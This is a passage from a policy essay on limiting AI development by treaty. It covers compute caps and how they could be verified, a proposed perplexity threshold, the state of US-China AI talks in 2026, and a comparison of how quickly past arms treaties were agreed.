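| Inspectors or devices at the chips | A banned run in a declared data centre | May expose secrets; many devices are unproven |
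| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and banned research | Depends on people who may fear their own government |

Tracking new chips is the most practical of these, because only a few companies can make them. Older chips are harder to track. Scher and colleagues would use intelligence agencies, sales records and surprise inspections to find them. They reject voluntary registration because neither superpower would believe the other had declared everything.

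Monitoring what the chips do is the least developed part. Scher and colleagues say that remote checks are at an early stage and that an owner might defeat some of them by not updating the chip's software. They would therefore start with inspectors who have continuous physical access, and hope to replace some of the visits later with tamper-resistant features in the chips. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and four colleagues identified six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work, but similarly warned that many of the necessary technologies had yet to be built or tested against serious attempts to cheat.

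A cheat could also divide a run among clusters that are each too small to declare. By the draft's figures, a hundred hidden clusters of sixteen H100s each would cost about $50 million in total. At full speed, they could together perform 10²⁴ operations in about a week, though slow connections between the sites would make a real run take much longer. The draft forbids linking clusters in this way, but to enforce that rule, inspectors would have to find out that the clusters were working together.

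A government could instead break the treaty openly by taking over its own declared data centres and starting a banned run. Scher and colleagues rely partly on military deterrence to prevent this, noting that chips gathered in known places are "easier to surveil and strike in a crisis of confidence". The threat of a strike may well deter cheating, but it also turns the register into a list of targets. By Coe and Vaynman's logic, a government that feared attack would be reluctant to hand over the register.

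### How long the cap would last

Even a perfectly enforced cap would weaken as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given level of ability falls to a third every year.

Suppose the best model at the time of signing took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, which is 500 times the cap of 10²⁴. If training efficiency triples every year, it will have grown 500-fold after about 5.7 years (log 500 ÷ log 3). A run at the cap could then produce a model as capable as the best one at signing. If efficiency grew sixfold each year, this would take about 3.5 years.

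The table also shows the wait until a run of 10²² operations could do the same, because runs below that size need no permission. The gap in that case is a factor of 50,000.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Wait at 10²⁴ operations | Wait at 10²² operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 15.3 years | 26.7 years |
| 3 times | 5.7 years | 9.8 years |
| 6 times | 3.5 years | 6.0 years |

These figures are based on the assumptions that improvement is steady, that the cap never changes, and that new methods help a small run as much as a large one. The last assumption may be too pessimistic, because some improvements help mainly at large scale. On the other hand, progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2. Another jump of that size would shorten the 5.7 years to about 3.9.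 The calculation also leaves out improvements developers make to a model after its main training, and it covers only the time they would take to catch up with the old frontier.

Limits on research would change the result more than any other measure. If they slowed the yearly gain from 3 times to 1.5 times, the cap of 10²⁴ would last 15 years instead of six. The draft would restrict research directly and also use its list of approved methods to keep new discoveries out of supervised runs. Scher and colleagues think monitoring is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. But a small team can work on an algorithm without a large data centre. Research limits are probably the hardest part of the draft to enforce, and many people would object to restricting scientists this way even if it worked.

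Governments could instead lower the thresholds every year. To keep pace with a threefold annual gain, they would have to divide the sixteen-chip limit by three each year. A single H100 would exceed the limit after about two and a half years, and inspectors would soon have to look for ordinary computers.

A compute cap that left research free would resemble the 1963 test ban, because it would restrict the part of the work that outsiders can see most easily and let the rest continue. But moving nuclear tests underground removed most of the fallout, whereas training a dangerous model with fewer chips would not make it safer and would make inspectors less likely to notice it.

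### Measuring the model instead

A limit on the model itself would not weaken this way. On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed one such measure in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Perplexity measures how uncertain those predictions are. A perplexity of two means the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

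Pachocki published the logarithm of this score for OpenAI's models. Lower values are better. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. A recent model that scored about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. He expects further important abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be.

He wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, that none of them will cross until they can understand and monitor AI better. OpenAI's leaders adopted the idea in their essay of 30 November. If new algorithms let a company reach 0.70 with a tenth of the chips, a limit at 0.70 would still apply.

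Pachocki admits that scores from different laboratories are hard to compare, because companies train on different data and divide text into tokens differently. His own figures come from a test on OpenAI's internal code, which competitors normally can't see. Microsoft has managed one direct comparison. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, announced that the company's MAI-2 Base model had scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test. The figures were comparable because OpenAI let Microsoft use the test and both companies divide text in the same way.

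Suleyman called this a special case and suggested measuring errors per byte of text instead of per token. That would correct for differences in tokens, but the scores would still depend on the choice of test. A model trained mainly on computer code will score better on code than on poetry, and a test in English could give a misleading score for a Chinese model. The United States and China would need a shared set of texts that favoured neither country's models and that no developer had used for training.

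The score also misses much of the progress in AI. Pachocki acknowledges that training a model to reason step by step makes it much more capable without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A perplexity limit would have missed most of the company's progress in between. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and Pachocki expects that near that minimum, small improvements in the score will mean large gains in ability.

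A treaty would also reverse developers' incentive on tests. They now want high scores, but a developer trying to stay under a limit would want a low one, and might get it by leaving text similar to the test out of the training data. To rule this out, inspectors would have to examine the model and how the company made it, which brings back the problem of inspectors seeing too much.

Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. He also did not specify who would verify the safety milestone, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). For now, perplexity is more useful as a warning sign alongside a compute cap than as a replacement for one.

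### Can the details wait?

David Manheim, who writes on AI policy, thinks that unclear technical terms are a poor reason to put off negotiations. Governments that share a clear goal can work out the rules as they negotiate, and many treaties have procedures for changing the rules later. He contrasts the nuclear treaties, which were all meant to prevent nuclear war, with the pandemic treaty that governments began to discuss in 2021. Those governments had not agreed on what the treaty was for, and in his view they made almost no real commitments.

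The test ban partly supports his view. Negotiators produced a useful treaty without solving the problem of underground tests. But although both superpowers had said for years that they wanted a complete ban, an unsettled question about inspections kept them from getting one.

Manheim's argument is strongest for details such as whether the cap should be 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ operations. A government may sign before it knows the exact threshold, which a technical body could settle and later revise. The argument is weaker for verification, which Manheim also regards as critical, because a government is unlikely to shut down its best laboratories before it knows how it would catch a rival that kept its own running.

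### What each agreement would need

A notification agreement needs very little checking. Drafters can limit it to incidents that affect another country, and the victims will discover some of those themselves, as Hugging Face did in July.

An agreement to keep weapons under human control is easy to draw narrowly but very hard to check. Nothing on the outside of a drone shows whether a person approved its target, and its owner could change whether approval is required with a software update. For nuclear weapons, inspectors would have to study launch procedures, which governments guard more closely than almost anything else. Such an agreement would have to rest on each side's own interest in keeping it, which is plausible for nuclear launches but much less so for drones in a war.

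Negotiators would have to choose between a development limit that is easy to check and one that lasts. A cap of 10²⁶ operations would be fairly easy to police, because a six-month run of that size needs at least 6,400 H100s at full speed, and inspectors could ignore small clusters. But if the best model had taken 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and efficiency tripled each year, developers could match that model within the cap after about 18 months. MIRI's much lower cap would last longer, but it would require inspections that neither superpower has accepted and research limits that may not be enforceable. Negotiators could probably draft the looser cap within a year or two if their leaders wanted it, and it would allow some time to develop better ways of checking.

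## Do the United States and China want an agreement?

Even a loose compute cap would need the consent of the American and Chinese governments, because nearly all the leading AI developers are based in one of those two countries. By the end of November 2026 the two governments had agreed on a dialogue about AI, a channel for reporting incidents and, by one official's account, a rule about military decisions. None of these agreements restricts what a developer may build.

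Governments have reached quick agreements by two routes. In the first, the few states that hold most of a technology settle the terms and others join afterwards. Three governments wrote the 1963 test ban, and about a hundred more signed it within months. In the second, willing states go ahead without the holdouts and hope the new rule will influence them anyway, as with the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions.

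### Two bans without the largest armies

Governments first tried to deal with mines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any party can block a text. In May 1996 those talks produced tighter restrictions but no ban. That October Canada invited sympathetic governments to Ottawa. At the end of the meeting Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by asking them to return by December 1997 to sign a treaty, for which Austria already had a draft.

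The final negotiations on the mine ban treaty, in Oslo in September 1997, allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, so no single state could block a decision. The United States wanted an exception for mines in Korea, another for anti-personnel mines packed together with anti-tank mines, and a delay before the main duties applied. The other delegations refused, and the United States did not join. In December, 122 states signed the treaty.

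The ban on cluster munitions followed the same pattern. These weapons scatter many small bombs, some of which don't explode at first and kill civilians later. Israel's heavy use of them in Lebanon in 2006 gave campaigners a new example. When governments again failed to agree to negotiate under the older convention, Norway started negotiations outside it. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel have joined neither ban.

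Some states that rejected the mine ban still changed their conduct, and the political scientist Adam Bower argued in *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017) that the ban had influenced them. The United States had stopped producing anti-personnel mines by the late 1990s, and in 2014 President Obama gave up using them outside Korea. The legal trade in mines almost disappeared. But the treaty doesn't explain all of these changes, because the United States had already banned its own exports in 1992, before the treaty, and had little use for mines in the wars it fought after the 1991 Gulf War.

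Much of this restraint ended during a major war. Russia has laid mines across Ukraine on a vast scale since 2022. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023. It had dropped Obama's limits on anti-personnel mines in 2020 and restored them in 2022, but in 2024 it sent Ukraine those mines too. Some members of the treaties also lost confidence in them. Lithuania left the cluster munitions convention in March 2025, and later that year Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the mine ban.

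### Could other countries limit AI development without them?

A useful way to compare such cases is to ask how many participants have to show restraint before those who do gain from it, even if everyone else carries on as before. The economist Thomas Schelling suggested this question in a 1973 article on hockey helmets and other choices that affect other people.

A country can get much of the benefit of a mine ban on its own, because clearing its fields and laying no more mines makes its farmers safer whatever Russia does. By the EPA's estimates, the United States would also have gained from cutting its CFC use alone. A limit on AI development would have to include at least the United States and China to reduce the danger much. If Norway, Brazil and Japan banned large training runs, American and Chinese companies would go on building more capable systems, and the danger to those three countries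 would hardly change.

An agreement between the United States and China alone would do some good, so negotiators would not have to satisfy a hundred governments first. But a majority vote, which got around the holdouts in Oslo, would not help if either country refused to join, because the point of the treaty is to include both.

Other countries have one strong form of leverage, because they make much of the equipment. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips, and South Korean companies make most of the fast memory used with them. Together, these countries could restrict the supply to both superpowers. They are unlikely to do so against Washington's wishes, because Taiwan and South Korea rely on American protection and the Dutch government has restricted ASML's sales to China partly under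 American pressure. They could help more with a limit that the superpowers had already accepted, by reporting where new chips went.

A development limit therefore has to take the first route, and its prospects depend on what Washington and Beijing want.

### What they have agreed so far

| Meeting | What officials announced | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | People should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Written accounts from both governments |
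| Beijing, May 2026 | The two governments will hold talks on AI | Statement by China's Foreign Ministry |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents | Separate written texts from each government |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | AI should always remain under human control | Chinese written account |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | People should take part in major military decisions | Television interview with Bessent |

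The Lima statement has the clearest wording of the five, because both governments published the same commitment about one specific decision. It included no details on how either government would carry out the commitment or show that it had.

At the Beijing summit in May, the two presidents agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", in the words of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Commentators on both sides then described the planned AI talks as a way to gain an advantage over the other. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials argued the talks would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington had asked for the talks because it feared China was pulling ahead.

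The first session took place in September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, as part of a round of trade talks. China's Commerce Ministry announced it on 24 September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, led the session, 聯合新聞網 reports. This arrangement puts the AI talks in the hands of senior officials who already meet regularly, but it also means that tariff disputes could disrupt the talks. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

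After the summit, each government published its own text. Both appear in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), and they are nearly identical except for the dialogue's name. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, and said both leaders had agreed to the term. The Chinese text called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". In both, the two countries agree to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to set up a channel for incidents, but neither text requires a government to report anything.

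Bessent was more specific in a speech on 10 November. He expected the next round to cover ways of testing advanced models before their release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue should also prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. China's public summary did not mention these topics, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), so they may have been topics that only the United States wanted to discuss.

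The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November contains one sentence on AI. Xi said that the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The sentence does not mention military decisions. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* noted that the United States had not published any account by the next day.

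The evidence for the understanding on military decisions is what Bessent told CNBC on 20 November; VOA did not find it in any written statement. According to The Straits Times, he described it in two ways, first saying that people should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and later that "no major military operation" should begin without a person.

The first version would cover every target chosen with software such as Maven. The second would change very little, since armies already need a commander's order to start a major operation. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, raises the same question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. By 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and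 Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

In Lima, the two governments issued matching written statements about nuclear weapons. By Shenzhen, the commitments had widened to military operations in general, but the evidence for them was one minister's recollection. A treaty needs agreed wording, which the governments have so far produced only for nuclear weapons.

### Has the channel started working?

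聯合新聞網 reported on 21 November that the two governments had set the next AI dialogue for 27 November. On 24 November the Chinese magazine Caixin, in a caption to Gilad Abiri's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described it as due that month. There seems to have been no public confirmation that the meeting took place.

The incident channel is also little more than an announcement. EconoTimes reports that, as of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff it, which incidents would qualify or what should happen after an alert. The same article cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

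Paul Triolo, the consultant who discussed the channel with VOA, said each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, so that officials would know about them. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and technical staff would have to run the channel. The reporting requirement may be the slowest step for the United States, where Amodei was still asking Congress for a federal safety law on 30 November.

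A working hotline can also stop working when the two countries need it most. China suspended a military hotline with the United States in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The two sides agreed to restore it in November 2023 but used it little afterwards, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Defence officials from both countries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 to work on improving crisis communication. An AI channel would be useful even if it covered only accidents in quiet times, but governments should not count on it during a crisis over Taiwan.

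### What Washington wants

Trump has often rejected international rules on AI. VOA reports that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology and calls it "almost completely good". When he agreed to the incident channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue with other countries "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

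Bessent's fear of falling behind is a more specific reason to refuse a limit. In June he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was that China would get ahead (Seth, 2026). An official who believes this will support talks that make the race safer, but will want proof that a limit would not let China catch up.

In November, however, Trump sounded more open to rules. After the Shenzhen meeting, he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted to regulate AI for safety and would work together on reasonable rules, according to Reuters' *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*.

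His statements are less contradictory than they look, because his strongest objections are to international bodies that could tell the United States what to do, and a deal between two presidents doesn't create one. MIRI's later draft treaty gives the United States and China vetoes, so it would suit him better than the earlier draft. But both drafts would stop American companies from building more capable models, which is hard to reconcile with his promise not to stifle the technology. "Reasonable rules" could mean shared methods for testing models, which would fit all his statements.

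Domestic pressure may also change the American position. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic asked for common limits eleven days after the Shenzhen meeting, so their request did not prompt what Trump agreed to there.

### What Beijing wants

China has been much friendlier to international governance of AI. In 2023 Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative, and in 2025 his government proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. Asia Times reports that China also formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026.

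Chinese officials, though, largely use "governance" to mean access to the technology. The 2023 initiative opposes exclusive blocs and technological monopolies that keep other countries from developing AI. In August 2025 the government published its "AI Plus" plan, which aims to have AI devices and agents in use across most of the economy by 2027 and almost everywhere by 2030. Nothing in these policies suggests that China would accept a slowdown, and a cap on training compute would conflict with them.

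Being behind the United States gives China another reason to refuse. A freeze would preserve the American lead, as the Baruch Plan would have done. Chinese leaders would probably want a limit that took effect only after their companies caught up, or at least one that came with better access to chips.

Xi's phrase about human control could still become more important than it looks. If Chinese officials decided that nobody can control systems beyond a certain level, their existing policy would give them a reason to stop below it. Altman and Brockman now draw roughly that conclusion about AI vastly beyond human understanding. In Caixin, Abiri proposes a smaller step that both governments might accept, which is to discuss at the next dialogue what developers must do before they release a system. This is close to Bessent's proposal on testing.

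### The chip dispute

On 16 November, just before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to advanced chips and servers, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. The H200, which requires a licence, is still the most advanced Nvidia chip China can buy. Bessent said China was ordering few H200s while it built its own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind".

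China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the rules, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). NDTV reports that the Commerce Ministry also threatened countermeasures. China could retaliate by letting its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States expire as scheduled at the end of the month.

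U.S. export controls on chips already limit AI development, but only in China. They make it harder for an American negotiator to persuade Beijing that a compute cap is about safety, since Washington has spent years trying to cut China's computing power for strategic reasons. They also encourage China to make more of its own chips. If it succeeds, inspectors will no longer be able to rely on a supply chain that runs through a few companies outside China, and a future cap will be harder to verify.

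However, the controls give the United States something to trade. It could offer China more chips in exchange for a shared cap and monitored data centres, which would let the United States see how China used the chips. Bessent has said that the controls protect America's lead and that Trump is taking a "very firm line" on chip sales, so neither man seems ready to make such an offer.

### Near the limit, or at the beginning?

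Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may already be close to the most the relationship can support. In panel remarks quoted by VOA, he said that America is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. That makes a limit unattractive to both countries. Zhu Feng, a dean at Nanjing University, said that the friendly meeting in Shenzhen would not change America's decision to compete with China.

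Other specialists see the same results as a start. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that even a modest agreement could provide a foundation for later cooperation. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic goal for the November round was to begin discussing how each country sees the risks. A Chinese analysis of the May summit (Fudan University, 2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

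The hotline of 1963 is the best precedent for the hopeful view, because American and Soviet negotiators finished the test ban five weeks after they signed the hotline agreement. But by then they had been negotiating a test ban for nearly five years. American and Chinese officials have held two formal meetings on AI, one in 2024 and one in September 2026, and may hold a third in November. The talks that began in 2024 lapsed when the American administration changed, so a first step may not lead to an agreement.

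McGuire's view fits the record better so far. Six months after the Beijing summit, the governments had not defined an incident or written a rule on military decisions, and neither had shown any sign that it would accept a limit on its own developers. But his judgement is about the present relationship, and Trump's language changed noticeably between September and November. The presidents are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, which would give them an early chance to put the military understanding in writing.

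### What each government might sign

Both governments want a notification agreement, at least in principle. They could turn the September announcement into a short written text within a year if they settled on a threshold and protected military secrets. Other countries don't need to wait for them, because any group of states would benefit from warning each other about escaped AI systems.

The two governments could also agree to keep people in control of nuclear launches, since both accepted the principle in 2024. A bilateral text would be easier for Washington than a UN one. The broader understanding from Shenzhen is far from a treaty, and drafters would most likely keep only the weak version about major operations. Willing states could ban some autonomous weapons on their own, as they did with mines, though Ukraine's experience suggests that states outside the ban would use those weapons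 in a serious war.

Neither government currently wants a limit on AI development. The United States fears losing its lead, while China fears that a limit would keep it in second place. No coalition of other countries can take their place in an agreement. The closest thing to a limit that both might discuss soon is a set of common rules for testing models before release. A limit on development would become realistic only if leaders in both countries came to see the next generation of AI as a greater threat than the rival country.

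## Do the five features explain speed, or were they read off the successes?

If the five features made earlier treaties fast, talks on a limit to AI development should be slow, because few of them apply to such a limit. But people usually compile the list by noting what fast treaties had in common, and slow treaties may have had the same features.

### A hundred imaginary treaties

Suppose governments attempt 100 treaties and finish 20 of them quickly. A historian studies those 20, finds that 16 followed a shock, and concludes that shocks make treaties fast.

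The historian has not looked at the other 80 attempts. If 64 of them also followed a shock, shocks were as common among the slow treaties as among the fast ones, and an attempt that followed a shock had the same one-in-five chance of being fast as any other. If only 16 of the 80 followed a shock, the conclusion is much better supported, because half of the 32 attempts that followed a shock were fast.

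Social scientists call the historian's mistake "selection on the outcome". The remedy is to calculate a likelihood ratio, which is the share of successes that have a feature divided by the share of failures that have it. The ratio is 1 in the first version of the example (80 per cent divided by 80 per cent) and 4 in the second (80 divided by 20). A feature with a ratio close to 1 is little use for prediction, however many fast treaties had it.

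### Fifteen negotiations

The table below puts six slow or failed efforts beside the fast and borderline treaties. Its entries follow these rules:

- Substitute: when talks opened, the main users already had another way to get most of the benefit.
- Shock: a sudden public event changed what governments thought was at stake, either during the talks or in the three years before them.
- Low military value: the leading military powers did not think they needed the restricted thing.
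- Narrow scope: the proposal covered one part of a larger problem and left out the part that governments disagreed about most.
- Major powers: the states with most of the restricted thing backed both the aim and the main terms when talks opened. (By the end of successful talks every signatory supports the text, so scoring support at that point would only restate the outcome.)

A question mark means that an informed person could reasonably score the entry the other way.

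| Negotiation | Time to agree on a text | Substitute | Shock | Low military value | Narrow scope | Major powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | | | | | | |
| Partial test ban | 10 days | Yes | Yes | No? | Yes | Yes |
| Outer Space Treaty | 5 months | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chernobyl conventions | 2 months | Not needed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Montreal Protocol | 9 months | No? | Yes? | Yes | Yes | No? |
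| Blinding lasers | 19 months | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No? |
| Anti-personnel mines | 11 months | Yes? | No | No? | Yes | No |
| Cluster munitions | 15 months | Yes? | Yes? | No? | Yes | No |
| **Borderline** | | | | | | |
| Biological weapons | 29 months | Yes | No | Yes? | Yes | No |
| INF missiles | 33 months or 6 years | Yes? | No | No | Yes | No |
| **Slow or failed** | | | | | | |
| Baruch Plan | No agreement | No | Yes | No | No | No |
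| Complete test ban, 1958–63 | No agreement | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Chemical weapons | 8 years | Yes? | Yes | Yes? | No | No? |
| Fissile material | No text since 1995 | Yes? | Yes? | Yes? | Yes? | Yes? |
| Kyoto Protocol | 32 months | No | No | Yes | No | No? |
| Autonomous weapons | No treaty since 2013 | No? | No | No | No? | No |
| **Fast cases with the feature** | | 5 of 6 | 4 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
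| **Slow cases with the feature** | | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| **Likelihood ratio** | | 2.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 6 | 2.6 |

The two Chernobyl conventions share a row because the same experts drafted them in the same weeks, and counting them separately would exaggerate the importance of shocks. Kyoto is among the failures because the United States, then the largest emitter, never joined, although governments drafted it about as quickly as the INF Treaty. The test-ban row covers only the earlier attempt at a complete ban, because governments needed about 32 months for the one they adopted in 1996.

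The cases are few and hand-picked, and anyone who scores them already knows how they ended. The table is an illustration, and the ratios would change with other cases.

Shocks and low military value barely distinguish the fast treaties from the slow ones. The rule for shocks slightly favors the slow treaties, because longer talks leave more time for a shock to occur. If only shocks before talks opened count, the slow group has two instead of four, and the ratio rises to about 1.7. The score for military value depends on which countries' militaries are considered. Most of the governments that banned mines and cluster munitions thought they could manage without them. Scoring those two treaties from the signatories' point of view also gives a ratio of about 1.7.

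Narrow scope best separates the fast cases from the slow ones. If scope had nothing to do with speed, randomly assigning the eight "yes" entries among the 13 fast and slow cases would produce a split this lopsided about once in 215 tries. For substitutes, a split at least as favourable to the fast group would occur about once in eight tries.

But a narrow proposal can still fail, as the partial test ban did in 1962. The Cuban missile crisis came between that refusal and the 1963 agreement. This suggests that a shock can matter a lot in a particular case, even if shocks do not predict speed in general.

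Major powers seldom backed a treaty's terms from the start, even in the fast cases. The European Community made more CFCs than the United States and opened the Montreal talks by asking for much weaker limits. The Pentagon gave up blinding lasers only a month before governments adopted the ban.

### Eight years of drafting on chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention followed a shock and banned a weapon that armies could arguably do without, yet it took more than two decades to negotiate. Governments in Geneva put chemical weapons on their agenda in 1968. When they split off biological weapons in 1971, they promised to keep negotiating about chemical ones, and they finished in September 1992.

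Serious drafting took the last eight of those years. In April 1984 George H. W. Bush, then the American vice-president, presented a draft to the Conference on Disarmament, a standing forum in Geneva that decides by consensus. Delegates compiled a "rolling text" that they carried over from year to year, with disputed passages in brackets.

Most of the delay came from inspections. Some ingredients of nerve gas and mustard gas also go into pesticides, plastics or ink, so inspectors would have to visit ordinary factories. The American draft would have given inspectors access "anytime, anywhere", which the Soviet Union refused until August 1987. American officials then began to worry about foreign inspectors at their own secret sites, and by 1991 they had retreated from the demand. Under the final compromise, a government may cover sensitive equipment and restrict where inspectors go, but the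 government must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is not cheating.

In March 1988 Iraq killed thousands of people in a gas attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja. The attack added urgency, but negotiators still had to work out how to inspect pesticide factories, and the talks lasted another four and a half years.

The biological weapons treaty is a useful comparison because it dealt with a similar kind of weapon in the same forum as the chemical weapons treaty. It took 29 months and has no inspectors. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) concludes that the lack of verification undermined it, while inspection powers have been vital to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which polices the chemical treaty. Inspections did not stop Syria, a member, from using chemical weapons, but the extra years spent on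 the chemical treaty still brought some benefit. A government that put speed first in an AI treaty might get one that a rival could break unnoticed.

The depth of the obligation, meaning how much a treaty requires states to change and reveal, slowed the chemical talks, but it is not among the five features. Few treaties go this deep. Outside nuclear arms control, Baker counts only two major agreements since the Second World War that required verification: the chemical weapons treaty and the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which capped tanks, artillery and aircraft on both sides of the Cold War divide.

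That treaty is hard for any simple theory to explain. It dealt with valuable weapons, covered 22 countries and required detailed inspections, yet negotiators finished it in 20 months, between March 1989 and November 1990. An earlier set of talks on forces in central Europe had opened in 1973 and produced nothing in 15 years. The biggest change between the two was that Gorbachev had come to power in Moscow and had already announced large troop cuts of his own. His arrival also unblocked the INF Treaty and helped the chemical talks, so a change of leader belongs on the list. But it is hard to use in a forecast, because nobody can say when the next such leader will take office, and all three examples depend on the same man.

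### The failure that had all five features

Nuclear weapons need either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. In September 1993 President Clinton proposed a treaty to ban making these materials for bombs, and that December the UN General Assembly endorsed the idea by consensus. In March 1995 the Conference on Disarmament agreed to negotiate the treaty.

This proposal had every advantage by the table's rules, though each can be disputed. The largest nuclear powers had more material than they needed, so their existing stocks were a good substitute for new production and their armed forces had little to lose. The proposal was narrow because it covered future production and not existing weapons, although the 1995 mandate allowed delegates to raise the issue of existing stocks. The main nuclear powers had accepted the mandate. The shock came in May 1998, when India and Pakistan tested nuclear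 weapons, and that August the conference finally set up a negotiating committee.

The committee met for about three weeks. The conference has to renew its committees every year and could not agree to renew this one. For several years China wanted parallel talks on weapons in space, and the United States refused. In May 2009 the members adopted a programme that included the fissile material talks, but Pakistan then blocked the procedural steps needed to begin them. Pakistani officials argue that a halt to production would lock in India's larger stock of material. More than 30 years after the mandate, there is still no treaty.

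The five features looked quite different for Pakistan, which had no surplus and whose army badly wanted more material. Because the conference decides by consensus, Pakistan's view outweighed everyone else's. Under consensus, conditions have to suit the state that objects most, and each state can hold out for a better deal. Where a majority can decide, the others may go ahead without a state that holds out too long.

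Moving a treaty to another forum can partly bypass a veto. In 1996 India blocked the comprehensive nuclear test ban in the same conference, so Australia took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. But the treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named countries, including India, ratify it.

### What the published lists contain

Researchers have drawn up their own lists of what makes arms control work, and most of them looked at failures as well as successes. In *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, Watts (2015) studied attempts to regulate weapons from poison to nuclear bombs and identified six traits that affect whether states will accept limits: how effective the weapon is, how new it is, how widely it is deployed, whether doctors can treat its wounds by ordinary means, how much it disrupts the existing order, and how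 notorious it is. He thinks effectiveness may matter most. In *Autonomous weapons*, Watts (2016) used the same traits to argue that states were unlikely to agree soon on specific rules for such weapons.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Scharre and Lamberth first weigh a weapon's military value against its horribleness. They then consider whether a limit is practical, which depends on whether the rule is clear, whether armies can obey it in war, whether states can check on each other, and how many states have to take part. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Brundage, Avin and colleagues, gives a shorter list with nearly the same contents.

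Military value is on all three lists. Narrow scope is on two of them, as the need for a clear line between what states may and may not do. Those two also include verification and the number of states, which are not among the five features. Substitutes appear only indirectly. Crootof's criterion, as Scharre and Lamberth summarise it, is that states resist giving up a weapon if it is their only means of achieving something. None of the lists includes a shock, although notoriety, on Watts's list, comes close.

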